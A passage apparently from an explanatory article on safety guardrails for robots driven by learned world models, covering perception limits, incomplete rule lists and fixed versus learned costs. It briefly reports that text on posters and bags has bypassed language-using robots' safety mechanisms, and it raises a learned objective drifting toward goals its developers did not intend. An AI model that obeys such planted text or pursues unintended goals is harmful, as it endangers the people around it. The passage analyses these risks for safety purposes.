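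The robot results support part of this advantage. RoboJEPA can take on a new task from a new photograph, without retraining or written instructions. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot safety research lab, report that text on posters and bags has bypassed the safety mechanisms of robots that do use language.

But the guardrail works only if the prediction is accurate. If the system does not recognise a child under a blanket, it predicts a zero chance of touching anyone, and even a very large penalty has no effect. Alt and colleagues argue more generally that software can check a robot's behaviour in the physical world only after perception systems turn that world into data, and that these systems are themselves unsafe. V-JEPA 2 has no built-in quantity that stands for "person". Developers would have to find one in its representation, and it might not match the human concept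 in unusual cases.

The list of guardrails may also never be complete. Alt and colleagues give the example of a kitchen with a child in it, where there are too many possible situations to define every safe movement in advance. A rule against collisions would not stop a robot from handing a knife to a toddler. A robot trained to imitate people would have some protection against this mistake, because recordings very rarely show people doing it.

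In 2022, LeCun published a design in which developers fix some costs and a trained network estimates the rest. Byrnes objected in 2023 that nobody knows how to write a fixed cost that would make a system care about people, and that the trained part could come to favour something its developers did not intend.

Explicit limits seem to work best on quantities that the machine measures directly, such as the position, speed and force of its own arm. The 13 cm limit is of this kind. Limits on harm, consent or danger are only as reliable as the learned concepts they depend on. Current practice mostly avoids the problem by separating robots from people. According to Alt and colleagues, most applications that involve contact still require a safety fence or something similar.
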